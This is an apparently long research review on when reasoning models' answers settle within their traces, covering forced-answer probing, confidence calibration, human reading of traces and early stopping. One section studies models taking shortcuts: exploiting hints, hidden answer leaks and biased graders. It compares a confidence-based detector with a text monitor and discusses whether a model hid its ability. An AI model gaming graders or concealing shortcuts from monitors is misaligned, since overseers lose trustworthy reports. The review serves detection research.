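
The doubt in sentence 5 may still be real. If the model had decided that the first Monday didn't count, it would have counted six gaps and answered Saturday. Resampling from sentence 5 would show how often this happens, which the forced answers can't. Cheng and colleagues' steering experiments suggested that a model can write "wait" out of real doubt without changing its answer.

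### Which earlier sentence mattered

To tell from the text when an answer was settled, a reader has to judge which sentences led to it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a closely related skill, identifying which earlier sentence a later one depends on.

Levy and colleagues took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 grade-school word problems, all of which the models solved. To find what a target sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the target again. The software always took the most probable token, so only the deletion could change the result. A second language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence if the rating was 2 or less and as independent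 if it was 8 or more, and they left out the cases in between. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written that sentence again.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. Each question showed the problem, the trace up to the target, and four marked sentences. Participants had to choose the only marked sentence that changed the target when deleted. As a hint, they saw the beginning of what the model wrote with that sentence deleted.

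They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent and the worst 12. Agreement among participants helped only a little. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of them chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct in 40 percent of cases. (The paper's abstract gives 42.)

Participants' background made no detectable difference. Those with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28 percent and the others 30. Familiarity with reasoning traces, frequent use of AI and more time spent on a question didn't help either. The only factor that mattered was which model wrote the trace. Participants scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 percent on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that something in Qwen3's text led readers to the wrong sentence, but there were only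 about 25 questions per model, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

The questions show why the scores were so low. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 correctly works out that 16 glasses cost $64, then writes, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought that sentence depended on the one that calculates the discounted price. The correct choice was the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model would have gone straight to stating the total.

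No careful reader would have chosen that sentence, and deleting it probably didn't affect the answer. The method counts any large change in the next sentence as a dependence, even if the model only does the same steps in a different order. So the experiment shows that people are bad at predicting how a deletion changes the model's next sentence, but it is weaker evidence that they can't find the sentence that settled the answer. It is still a good reason not to infer much from a single recheck, because DeepSeek-R1 rechecked its result here only if the trace began with a particular filler phrase.

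### Language models as readers

In a more relevant test, Du and colleagues asked whether language models can tell from the text which steps changed the chance of reaching the final answer. They again measured a step's importance by its advantage, and counted the step as consequential if they were at least 95 percent sure it had changed the share of continuations reaching the answer by more than 10 percentage points.

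Two rechecks in a geometry trace show why it is hard to tell from the wording when an answer is settled. In the first, the model writes that it may have set up the problem wrong and should look again, but its chance of reaching its final answer does not change. In a later one, it writes that it may have put point A in the wrong place. It then finds a sign error, and the chance rises from about 52 to 94 percent. The two rechecks are worded nearly the same way, so readers who have learned to ignore rechecks would miss the one that nearly settled the answer.

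Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, to rate the advantage of each step. They also trained versions of these models, called critics, on the measured effects. The results below are for responses by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, in which only about 2 percent of steps were consequential.

Even a perfect reader couldn't score 100 percent on this test, because the labels are estimates from a limited number of continuations. To find a realistic ceiling, the researchers used half the continuations to predict the labels they got from the other half. On a score that combines how many consequential steps a reader finds with how many of its choices are right, the best untrained model reached about a ninth of the ceiling. On a set of competition problems the critics had not trained on, it reached about a sixth.

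The critics did much better, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows how often they were right about the 0.5 percent of steps they rated most important.

| | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics, held-out responses from the training sets | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Critics, new problem set | 55–72% | 18–29% |
| Ceiling | 61–62% | 56–72% |

Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. In responses with a wrong answer, the step that states the answer is often consequential, and a critic can find that step without understanding the reasoning. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognize than the idea that makes a solution work. Rescoring the critics without the answer statements would help show how much each reason contributes.

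The first explanation also means that readers are sometimes right to wait for the stated conclusion. If a model without a thinking mode makes up a wrong answer in its last line, the answer settled in that line. Lorup's results suggest that this is less common in long reasoning traces, since the wrong answers there had usually settled thousands of tokens before the end.

The poor results on correct responses may mean that the text lacks the information. Larger critics did little better than small ones, which supports this explanation, but they had only about 1,200 responses to learn from, so the results don't prove it.

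### Studies of people reading traces

Some user studies test whether people understand a trace, while others only ask people whether they think they understand it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) collected opinions in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, using questions about which events happened at the same time. They compared four kinds of text: raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, its explanations of them, and short traces a program assembled from the relevant facts. According to the method description, 25 people rated each kind, 100 in total, but the introduction mentions 125 people in five groups. Each person saw five examples and gave ratings from 1 to 5.

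| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Assembled traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood how the model reasoned | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People clearly disliked reading the raw traces. But nobody checked whether participants who said they understood the reasoning actually did, and one result suggests that their ratings are a poor guide to understanding. When participants rated how well the text helped them see why the model had reached its conclusion, the assembled traces scored highest, at 4.86, even though a program had built them and they didn't record any model's reasoning. Evidently, a tidy justification feels to readers like an explanation of what the model did.

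*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) did test comprehension. Eighteen people worked with DeepSeek-R1 traces on a reading question, a word problem and a logic puzzle, either as plain text or in one of two interactive diagrams. With the diagrams, they summarized the model's strategy more accurately and found the task less tiring. The study measured how well people understood the text, and Felder and colleagues make no claim about how well the text matches the model's underlying computation.

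Their diagrams could even lead readers to date confidence too late. A language model sorts the steps of each trace into phases, with "First Answer" in the second phase and "Stating Confidence" in the last. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 works out that a girl needs another $5 to buy a wallet, confirms this in several ways, and finally writes that it thinks $5 is correct. Only this last remark gets the confidence label. Someone using the diagram to find when the model became confident would naturally look there, but the label only marks where the model mentioned its confidence.

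Readers also look in different places in a long trace. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a trace containing errors and surveyed them on how they had examined it. Some started with the model's plan. Others went to the key assumptions or results, or looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. These habits could easily lead readers to date the model's confidence differently in the same trace. Someone who looks for results will tend to pick a stated conclusion, while someone who looks for repetition is more likely to mistake a late recheck for real uncertainty.

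Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, which draws links between steps and flags possible errors. Sixteen people used it for diagnostic tasks on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool works better than reading plain text, but the interviews had no plain-text condition and collected ratings rather than scored answers, so they are evidence only of what participants thought of the tool.

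One participant noticed DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence rise as it worked out how many times the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had come to bat. It first gave the statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure", then later repeated them as facts, although it had found no new evidence. Anyone who started reading at the later passage would have thought the model had reliably recalled them.

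### Confidence stated in words

A model's wording may become firmer just because it has repeated a claim. To check whether this is typical, researchers usually ask the model how confident it is, because remarks such as "I'm not sure" are hard to compare across traces.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models state their confidence by choosing one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't write long traces, on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's confidence was better calibrated, meaning closer to its actual accuracy. The listed results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

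Yoon and colleagues tracked how confidence developed by cutting each trace at every tenth of its length and asking for an answer and a confidence range at each cut. They used factual questions, where cutting a trace short has little effect on accuracy. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved along the trace, but the other models' calibration did not improve consistently.

The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on trivia questions. The gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a correct answer a higher confidence than a wrong one. For the middle rows, GPT-4.1 edited the trace before the model rated its confidence.

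| Trace given to the model | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 15.0 | 0.69 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 16.1 | 0.73 |
| Without words such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 10.9 | 0.84 |
| Complete | 72.7% | 4.2 | 0.78 |

The complete trace raised accuracy by only three points but cut the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by more than two-thirds. Text that doesn't change the answer can therefore still help the model judge how far to trust it. Most of the benefit seems to come from considering alternatives, since without them the gap was as large as with no trace. Hedging words lowered the stated confidence to a more realistic level, but the model was better at separating right answers from wrong ones without them.

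In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the same distilled model names the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes and would give this answer at any point in the trace. Its stated confidence rises when it recalls a supporting fact, falls when it considers Pericles, and rises again when it rejects him. The passage about Pericles does express doubt, but a reader who took this to mean that the answer was still open would be wrong.

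In these tests, the researchers asked the models directly how confident they were, and some of the models rarely considered their own confidence unless the researchers made them. The distilled model seldom gave a figure below 55 percent. Appending "Wait" to make the models think longer didn't reliably improve their calibration further.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives a less favorable example, a trace in which gpt-oss-20b first writes "maybe in 2005" and later states that year fairly confidently, although it is wrong. This is only one trace, but it resembles the Yankees' statistics case.

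*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) measures how well Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated experts' confidence in statements from climate reports. On average, its estimates were 6 percentage points too high with no reasoning and 21 points too high with a limit of 384 reasoning tokens. These figures don't measure the model's confidence in its own answers, and they compare separate runs rather than points along one trace.

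*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning instead made models less overconfident on problems with several solutions. This may be because continuing to find new solutions is evidence that the model's first list was incomplete.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a theory of why confidence might rise without accuracy. It assumes that a model picks a hypothesis at the start and that everything it writes afterwards depends on that hypothesis. As the text becomes more consistent with the hypothesis, confidence rises, but the chance of being right stays the same. This conclusion follows largely from the assumption that the model never drops its first hypothesis, so the theory can't apply to traces such as DeepSeek-R1's on the Python question, where the answer changed halfway through.

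Whether confidence rises seems to depend on the task and on what the researchers ask. A rise is weak evidence that an answer is right, including for forced answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that Qwen3-VL-8B gave to its eventual answer on visual mathematics problems, and found that it rose at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. This isn't surprising, because by the end the model has written an argument for the answer in both cases.

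A confidence figure can also be accurate on average without depending much on the trace. A model that gets 70 percent of geometry questions right could output "70 percent" every time without using its working. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested for this in Qwen3-VL-4B, which answers questions about images, and in a version trained to state its confidence more accurately. The models' confidence was higher when the researchers blocked attention to the whole trace than when they blocked attention to three-quarters of it.

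To examine rechecks directly, they also cut traces just before phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" and again after the sentence that followed, and measured the model's confidence in its final answer at both points. Confidence changed by 0.02 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 78.5 percent of cases for the original model and 49 percent for the trained one. It did not drop systematically in either model.

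This is another reason not to read each recheck as new doubt. But the first cut comes immediately before the "wait", when the model's confidence may already have fallen. If low confidence leads a model to backtrack, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest, the drop would come before the first cut and this comparison would miss it. The result also may not apply to larger reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues' distilled model rated its confidence much less accurately when its trace lacked the detours, so its ratings did depend on what it had written.

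### A protocol for dating a trace by eye

Readers can find out how far off their own dates are if they commit to a date before they see any measurements:

1. Choose the event to date, such as the first mention, the settling point or the stated conclusion, and write it down.
2. Read the trace one sentence at a time, with the final answer hidden. Mark the sentence where the event seems to happen and note why. A reader looking for the settling point may need to revise the mark as the trace goes on, but should fix it before going further.
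3. Force an answer after every sentence, ideally with two different cues, and find the measured settling point. For the first mention or the stated conclusion, locate the event in the text as well, so that the two dates can be compared.
4. Subtract the measured position from the marked one, in tokens. A positive result means that the reader was late.

In the trace about the club, a reader looking for the settling point would be 39 tokens late if they marked sentence 6 and 28 tokens early if they marked sentence 1. These errors average only 5.5 tokens because their opposite signs partly cancel, so it is better to report each error or the average absolute error. Sentence 1 would be exactly right for a reader marking the first mention.

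The report should also include the length of the trace and the spacing of the checkpoints. An error of 39 tokens is a third of this trace but a negligible part of one with 16,000 tokens. If the forced answers are 2,048 tokens apart, as in Lorup's experiment, a difference of a few hundred tokens may come entirely from the spacing.

With enough traces, readers can also compare their dates with those given by a simple rule, as Subhnil and colleagues did for their probes. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rule might place every settling point 36 percent of the way through the trace, the median in Lorup's data. If a reader's dates are no more accurate than the rule's, the wording has not helped the reader find the settling point.

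## What early confidence says about the quality of the reasoning

Settling early isn't a reliable sign that an answer is correct. DeepSeek-R1 settles early on many recall questions it answers correctly, but Lorup's Qwen3.5-9B also settled early on wrong answers to hard problems. The confidence curve can look much the same in both cases.

### Three causes of an early answer

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question wherever its trace is cut off, even when none of the trace is kept. The question may be easy enough for the model to answer correctly without reasoning. The model may have taken a shortcut, such as copying C from a hint in the prompt. Or it may have settled on C by mistake and then written a trace that defends it.

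An experimenter can usually tell these apart with an answer key and a second run without the hint. The same test works for a loophole in the grading program, except that the experimenter regrades the old answer with a corrected program.

| Cause | Compared with the answer key | Without the hint or loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Right | Still right |
| Shortcut | Right or wrong | Answer changes or loses its credit |
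| Wrong answer defended | Wrong | Same wrong answer |

The experimenter has to repeat the second run several times, because a model that solves a problem half the time and ignores the hint will, by chance, be right with the hint and wrong without it in a quarter of paired runs. The experimenter also has to know what the shortcut is.

### Premature confidence and flawed traces

*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether early confidence is associated with bad reasoning. The study used two 32-billion-parameter models, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on questions about common sense (CSQA), graduate-level science (GPQA), logic from the law-school admission test (LSAT) and long stories such as murder mysteries (MuSR).

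They cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced checkpoints, from 0 to 100 percent of its length. At each one, they drew several forced answers and measured confidence as the share that matched the model's final answer. They computed the Spearman rank correlation between confidence and checkpoint order. This correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every step and around 0 if it has no trend. They called a trace premature if the correlation was below 0.4 and progressive otherwise.

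To count flaws, they had OpenAI's o3-mini break each trace into single claims and check every claim against the question and the earlier claims.

| Questions | Flaws per premature trace | Flaws per progressive trace | Premature traces with a flaw | Progressive traces with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
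| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Gai and colleagues' description of the gap as large and consistent is true mainly of CSQA. On GPQA and MuSR, premature traces had only about a tenth more flaws, and on MuSR they had fewer at some other thresholds.

Wrong answers usually come with flawed reasoning, so the researchers also looked at correct answers alone. Among these, o3-mini found a flaw in 10.0 percent of premature traces and 4.8 percent of progressive ones on CSQA, and in 71.4 and 56.8 percent on GPQA. Premature traces were still flawed more often, but the CSQA gap shrank from 24 percentage points to 5, so wrong answers account for much of the original gap.

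The paper's main text reports a larger contrast for correct answers on CSQA, 12.5 percent for the premature group against 3.7 percent, but it uses a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.4. At 0.45, the figures are 7.4 and 5.0 percent. These shifts suggest that the premature group was small. Its rates at thresholds of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 would fit 2 of 20, 2 of 27 and 4 of 32 traces.

The most common flaw was a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning before it, as you'd expect if the model had settled on its answer in advance. For example, Gai and colleagues describe a CSQA question about James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program. The model writes that James would probably favor option D, "control model", but it answers A, "manual". At every checkpoint, at least 92 percent of the forced answers were A.

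But this example doesn't seem to show a contradiction. The question asks which idea James might *not* like, so if he would favor D, the model was right to reject it. The monitor seems to have flagged the trace by mistake, and the flaw counts may include other such errors. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced o3-mini as the monitor on CSQA, the two agreed on whether a trace had any flaw in 83.8 percent of cases, and the gap between premature and progressive traces narrowed, with 30.0 percent for premature traces and 20.4 percent for progressive ones.

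Another of their examples is clearer. When asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, the model reasons that murder doesn't prevent a person from going to jail and probably causes it, but it then chooses "go to jail".

### What a rank correlation misses

A rank correlation measures whether confidence rises, not how high it is. A curve that climbs from 0.950 to 1.000 in ten equal steps scores a perfect 1 and counts as progressive, although the answer was nearly settled before the model wrote anything. The invented trace used earlier to compare settling rules moves from doubt to confidence but scores only about 0.95.

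The size and timing of the rise also have little effect on the correlation. If confidence is 0 with no trace and 1 at the other ten checkpoints, the correlation is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if confidence stays at 0 for the first ten checkpoints and reaches 1 only at the last. Both traces count as progressive, even though one answer arrived in the first tenth of the trace and the other in the last tenth.

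Small fluctuations can change the classification. If confidence in the late answer fluctuates between 0.1 and 0.2 with no trend before jumping to 1, the correlation falls to about 0.25, so the answer counts as premature even though it arrived at the very end. If confidence only fluctuates around a constant level, whatever that level is, the correlation will reach 0.4 by chance about 11 percent of the time. If all eleven values are identical, the correlation is undefined.

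A low, flat curve tends to count as premature confidence. Gai and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 467 + 524 − 55 = 936. The model learned to skip its reasoning. When told to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles and made 169 reasoning errors, while a model that still wrote traces solved 98 and made 2 errors. The researchers describe the first model's curves as low and flat, with an average correlation of 0.11, and treat this as premature confidence. But for Countdown they measured agreement with the correct answer, so a low curve may just mean that the model was wrong.

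A confused model that switches between answers for most of its trace will often get a low correlation, and its reasoning will probably contain more mistakes. This could explain part of the link between low correlation and flawed reasoning. Reporting the confidence at the first checkpoint alongside the correlation would separate these traces from traces where the model was confident from the start.

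### Training a model to become confident later

Gai and colleagues also used the confidence curve to train models. They started from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of responses to each question and learns from how each compares with the others. If r is a response's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The researchers changed the advantage to

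A′ = A − η(0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀)

Here c₂₀ is the confidence 20 percent of the way through the trace, and so on, and η sets the strength of the correction. Early confidence lowers the advantage and late confidence raises it. In this formula, confidence means agreement with the *correct* answer, so the researchers could reuse the program that grades final answers. This definition also gives partial credit to a trace that reaches the correct answer late and then loses it.

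The table gives the sum in parentheses for several simple curves. A negative sum raises the advantage.

| Agreement with the correct answer | Sum |
|---|---|
| Right at every checkpoint | 0 |
| Wrong at every checkpoint | 0 |
| Even climb from 0 to 1 | −0.70 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 between 40 and 60 percent | −0.90 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 between 80 and 100 percent | −0.50 |
| Right up to 40 percent, wrong afterwards | +0.90 |

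Gai and colleagues say that the method rewards gradual growth in confidence, but it gives a higher reward for a sudden jump halfway through than for a steady rise. The new term does not penalize a trace that supports a wrong answer from start to finish. It adds the same amount to that trace's reward as to that of a trace that is right from the start, so the wrong trace loses only the usual reward for a correct answer.

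The trained models nevertheless did better than models trained with ordinary GRPO.

| Test | Model | Ordinary training | With confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easier | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Countdown, harder | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| SciQA (science) | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |
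| AIME 2025, any of 64 tries | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The AIME gain is two problems out of 30. The large gain on harder Countdown puzzles also calls for some caution, because ordinary training seems to have stalled there. The ordinary model solved only 24.0 percent of the puzzles even with 128 tries at each, so it was mostly repeating the same failures, and almost any change that made it explore more might have helped. Accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points when the researchers applied the new term only to correct responses, which removes the partial credit.

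Correct answers also came with flawed traces less often. The share fell from 23.5 to 9.2 percent on the harder puzzles, and from 58.3 to 43.4 percent for the smallest model on SciQA. In a separate test, the researchers added misleading hints to mathematics questions. The 7-billion-parameter model mentioned the hint in 22.2 percent of its AIME traces, up from 15.2 percent, but most traces still left it out.

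The method may also cause problems on easy questions. If all the responses to a question are right, their ordinary advantages are zero and only the confidence term remains. The model then learns to produce traces in which confidence in the correct answer stays low for longer. It could do this by opening with filler or a wrong candidate, neither of which improves the reasoning. Once training has rewarded the shape of the confidence curve, the curve is also weaker evidence that the model derived its answer. The Countdown runs needed 480 forced answers per question, because they took ten samples at each of six checkpoints in eight responses.

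Gai and colleagues report that premature confidence increases with both difficulty and model size. They argue that on hard puzzles, a model so rarely writes a trace with rising confidence that training has little to reinforce. But their training score compares forced answers with the correct one, so a model that is wrong throughout scores 0 and looks more premature than one that reaches the correct answer gradually. More frequent failures on hard puzzles would be enough to produce the trend with difficulty. The increase with size, which they found in untrained Qwen3 models on chemistry questions, may not reflect worse reasoning either, since larger models can answer more questions without any reasoning.

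### Detecting shortcuts from the area under the curve

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* presents a detector that uses the level of confidence. At the end of each reasoning step, the detector inserts the tag that opens the answer and reads the probability, p, of every possible next token. It measures confidence as the sum of p × ln(p), which is the negative of the distribution's entropy. This sum is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and −0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. A large area under the curve of confidence across the steps means that the model was confident early, and the detector flags the trace as a shortcut.

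They tested it on three kinds of shortcut:

- An explicit hint told the model that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value.
- A hidden hint gave the answer away without saying so. In the mathematics problems, it appeared as the question's index number, and the model learned in training to use it.
- A biased grader accepted any answer divisible by 5 in mathematics, or any solution containing the digit 2 in programming.

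A trace counted as a shortcut in the hint setting if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it, and in the biased-grader setting if the answer passed the biased grader but failed the correct one.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines the share of shortcuts found with the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The text monitor is GPT-4o.

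| Task and shortcut | Detector AUC | Detector F1 | Text monitor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.784 | 0.732 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.622 |
| Mathematics, biased grader | 0.928 | 0.906 | 0.602 |
| Programming, explicit hint | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.627 |
| Programming, hidden hint | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.384 |
| Programming, biased grader | 0.773 | 0.796 | 0.522 |

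The detector works well on two of the mathematics shortcuts and poorly on explicit hints in programming. If half the traces in a test were shortcuts, flagging every trace would give an F1 of 0.67. The researchers attribute the weaker programming results to longer answers, and reading only the answer's first token probably doesn't help. An older detector, which samples eight answers at each step, was about equally accurate on mathematics but took roughly 11 times as long.

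The result depends on whether confidence is measured in the model's own answer or in the correct one. When the researchers measured the model's support for the correct answer, the AUC was 0.947 for hidden mathematics hints but 0.100 for the biased grader. A model that has learned to output multiples of 5 can be sure of its answer while giving little support to the correct one. The confidence term that Gai and colleagues use in training has the same weakness.

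Asking the model whether its answer would pass the grader also worked badly. For explicit programming hints, the AUC was 0.135, so the model usually reported less confidence when it took the shortcut. The researchers interpret this as the model hiding its ability. A simpler reading is that the model couldn't solve these problems without the hint, and its doubts were justified.

These scores don't show that the detector can distinguish a shortcut from an easy question. For the mathematics tests, the researchers kept only challenging problems, so few of the faithful traces should have been confident from the start. On recall questions that DeepSeek-R1 can answer immediately, the area would be large even without a shortcut. Removing the hint is still necessary to determine whether the model used one.

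### Wrong answers in models that read images

A confidence curve doesn't reliably expose honest mistakes either, because confidence can rise almost as fast toward a wrong answer as toward a right one. *The Cost of Reasoning* helps explain why with a masking experiment on a model that answers questions about images.

The researchers took 3,900 traces in which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its answer, replaced each mention with a placeholder, and remeasured the probability of the same answer. They scored how well this probability separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

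| Text before the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 |
| Complete trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Much of the added confidence apparently came from the model having already written the answer. Masking the answer helped far less on visual mathematics problems, where it raised the score from 0.115 to only 0.200, compared with 0.522 without a trace. In those problems, the steps leading to the answer may reveal it even when it is masked.

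Sampling ten complete responses and counting how many agreed was much more informative on those problems. This score rose from 0.345 without reasoning to 0.684 with it. Each response starts again from the question, so a mistake leads to high agreement only if it recurs independently in many of them.

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, measured when wrong answers settle. They scored every option at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the trace, and counted an error as settled at the first checkpoint from which the wrong option ranked first and stayed there. Averaged across five sets of multiple-choice questions, 33.8 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors had settled by the midpoint.

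So about two-thirds of the errors settled later. Pan and colleagues give no matching figure for correct answers, so the result can't show whether early settling is a warning sign. Their rule also doesn't account for the size of the lead. In their figures, the correct option led 0.285 to 0.268 before the trace, and the wrong one led 0.285 to 0.266 a quarter of the way through. A lead of 0.019 hardly shows commitment, though these look like averages, which can hide confident choices in individual traces.

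They also checked whether the model had evidence against its wrong answer. They replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one while keeping the trace fixed, and measured how much support each option lost. By the end of the trace, when the text had settled on the wrong option, the real image still added 0.074 to the correct option's score and only 0.015 to the wrong option's.

This is a more specific test for a wrong answer that the model is justifying, because it shows which part of the input the model neglected. When Pan and colleagues shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image, it corrected 7.2 to 17.8 percent of its wrong answers, depending on the questions, and changed 1.4 to 3.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Most of the errors remained, so neglecting the image was probably not the only cause.

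### The car-wash question

*Committed Before Reasoning* examines a wrong answer that occurs without a hint or an image. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive, because the car must be there to be washed.

Qwen3-8B answered the question 210 times under five different prompts, half the time with its thinking mode on. It recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no recommendation 6 times. Even when the prompt stated that the car was parked in the user's driveway, the model recommended walking in 85 to 100 percent of the sampled responses. In one trace, it briefly considered that the car might already be near the car wash, then dropped the point without working out where the car was.

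The first version of the experiment instead suggested that thinking helped. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, between 45 and 95 percent of the thinking-mode responses recommended walking, depending on the prompt. But 35 of the thinking-mode responses contained no recommendation, and in 31 of those the limit had cut the model off while it was still thinking. The analysis had counted these unfinished responses as avoiding the mistake.

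With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every response finished, and the rate of wrong answers rose to 85 to 100 percent, the same range as without thinking. Thinking may still have helped a little, since 9 of the 10 correct answers came with thinking on.

The similar rates with and without thinking suggest that the model usually has its wrong answer from the start, but they don't show when in a trace the model settles on it. The study tried to find that point with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle reported "walk" in 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking. On unrelated text, it chose "walk" over "drive" only 4 times out of 23.

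However, the oracle also reported "walk" in 5 of 6 responses where the model was about to recommend driving. The study takes this as a sign that walking is the model's default answer, which longer reasoning occasionally overrides late. But a reading taken immediately before the word "drive" should reflect the decision to drive if it reflects any decision. The oracle may have picked up only that the question concerns a short trip. Asking about a car wash 30 kilometers away would give a better baseline than unrelated text.

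The oracle's answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the activations included the recommendation itself, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 if asked an open-ended question about what answer the model would give.

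## Stopping the model at the settling point

On Lorup's hard problems, Qwen3.5-9B wrote more than half of its thinking after its answer had settled. A program that ended each trace at that point would save those tokens, but it would have to recognize the point while the model was still writing. Early stopping therefore tests whether anything in a partial trace, or in the model's activations, distinguishes a settled answer from one the model will revise.

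### Hindsight and live stopping

Once a trace is complete, an experimenter can find its settling point and cut the trace there without changing the model's accuracy. A rule that stops the model while it is still reasoning can use only the forced answers so far, and those can't show whether the answer will change later.

Lorup compared the two on the same Qwen3.5-9B traces. The live rules ended a trace as soon as two or three forced answers in a row agreed, and returned that answer. The token figures are multiples of the full trace's length and include the tokens in the forced answers.

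| Stopping rule | Hard set: accuracy change | Hard set: tokens | Confirmation set: accuracy change | Confirmation set: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling point, in hindsight | 0 | 0.44× | 0 | 0.35× |
| Three answers agree | −9.2 points | 0.45× | −2.4 points | 0.56× |
| Two answers agree | −13.7 points | 0.30× | −4.5 points | 0.40× |

On the hard set, stopping after three matching answers used almost the same number of tokens as stopping in hindsight, but lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. Once an answer settles, it must appear at two more checkpoints before the rule stops the trace, which takes another 4,096 tokens. Since the average length was still nearly the same, the rule must have stopped many other traces before their answers had settled.

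The loss was smaller on the confirmation set, probably because answers there settled sooner. With checkpoints every 2,048 tokens, the three-answer rule can't stop a trace before token 6,144. On average, answers on the confirmation set had settled well before then, but those on the hard set settled later.

### Why agreement misleads

Lorup's rule is a coarser version of one that Liu and Wang proposed in 2025. They forced an answer at the end of every sentence and, by default, stopped the model once ten answers in a row agreed. Ten sentences may cover only a few hundred tokens. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues reran the rule on Qwen3-4B in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026). Accuracy fell from 94.0 to 61.5 percent on MATH-500 and from 69.1 to 28.9 percent on AIME problems. These figures come from researchers proposing a competing method, and the rule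 might have done better with different settings.

Agreement among forced answers misleads because a model can give the same answer for a while and then revise it. It may have made a mistake that it hasn't rechecked yet, or it may be repeating a placeholder, as Mo and colleagues' model did with its ten answers of 37. Until the model revises its answer, its forced answers look just like those of a model that has settled.

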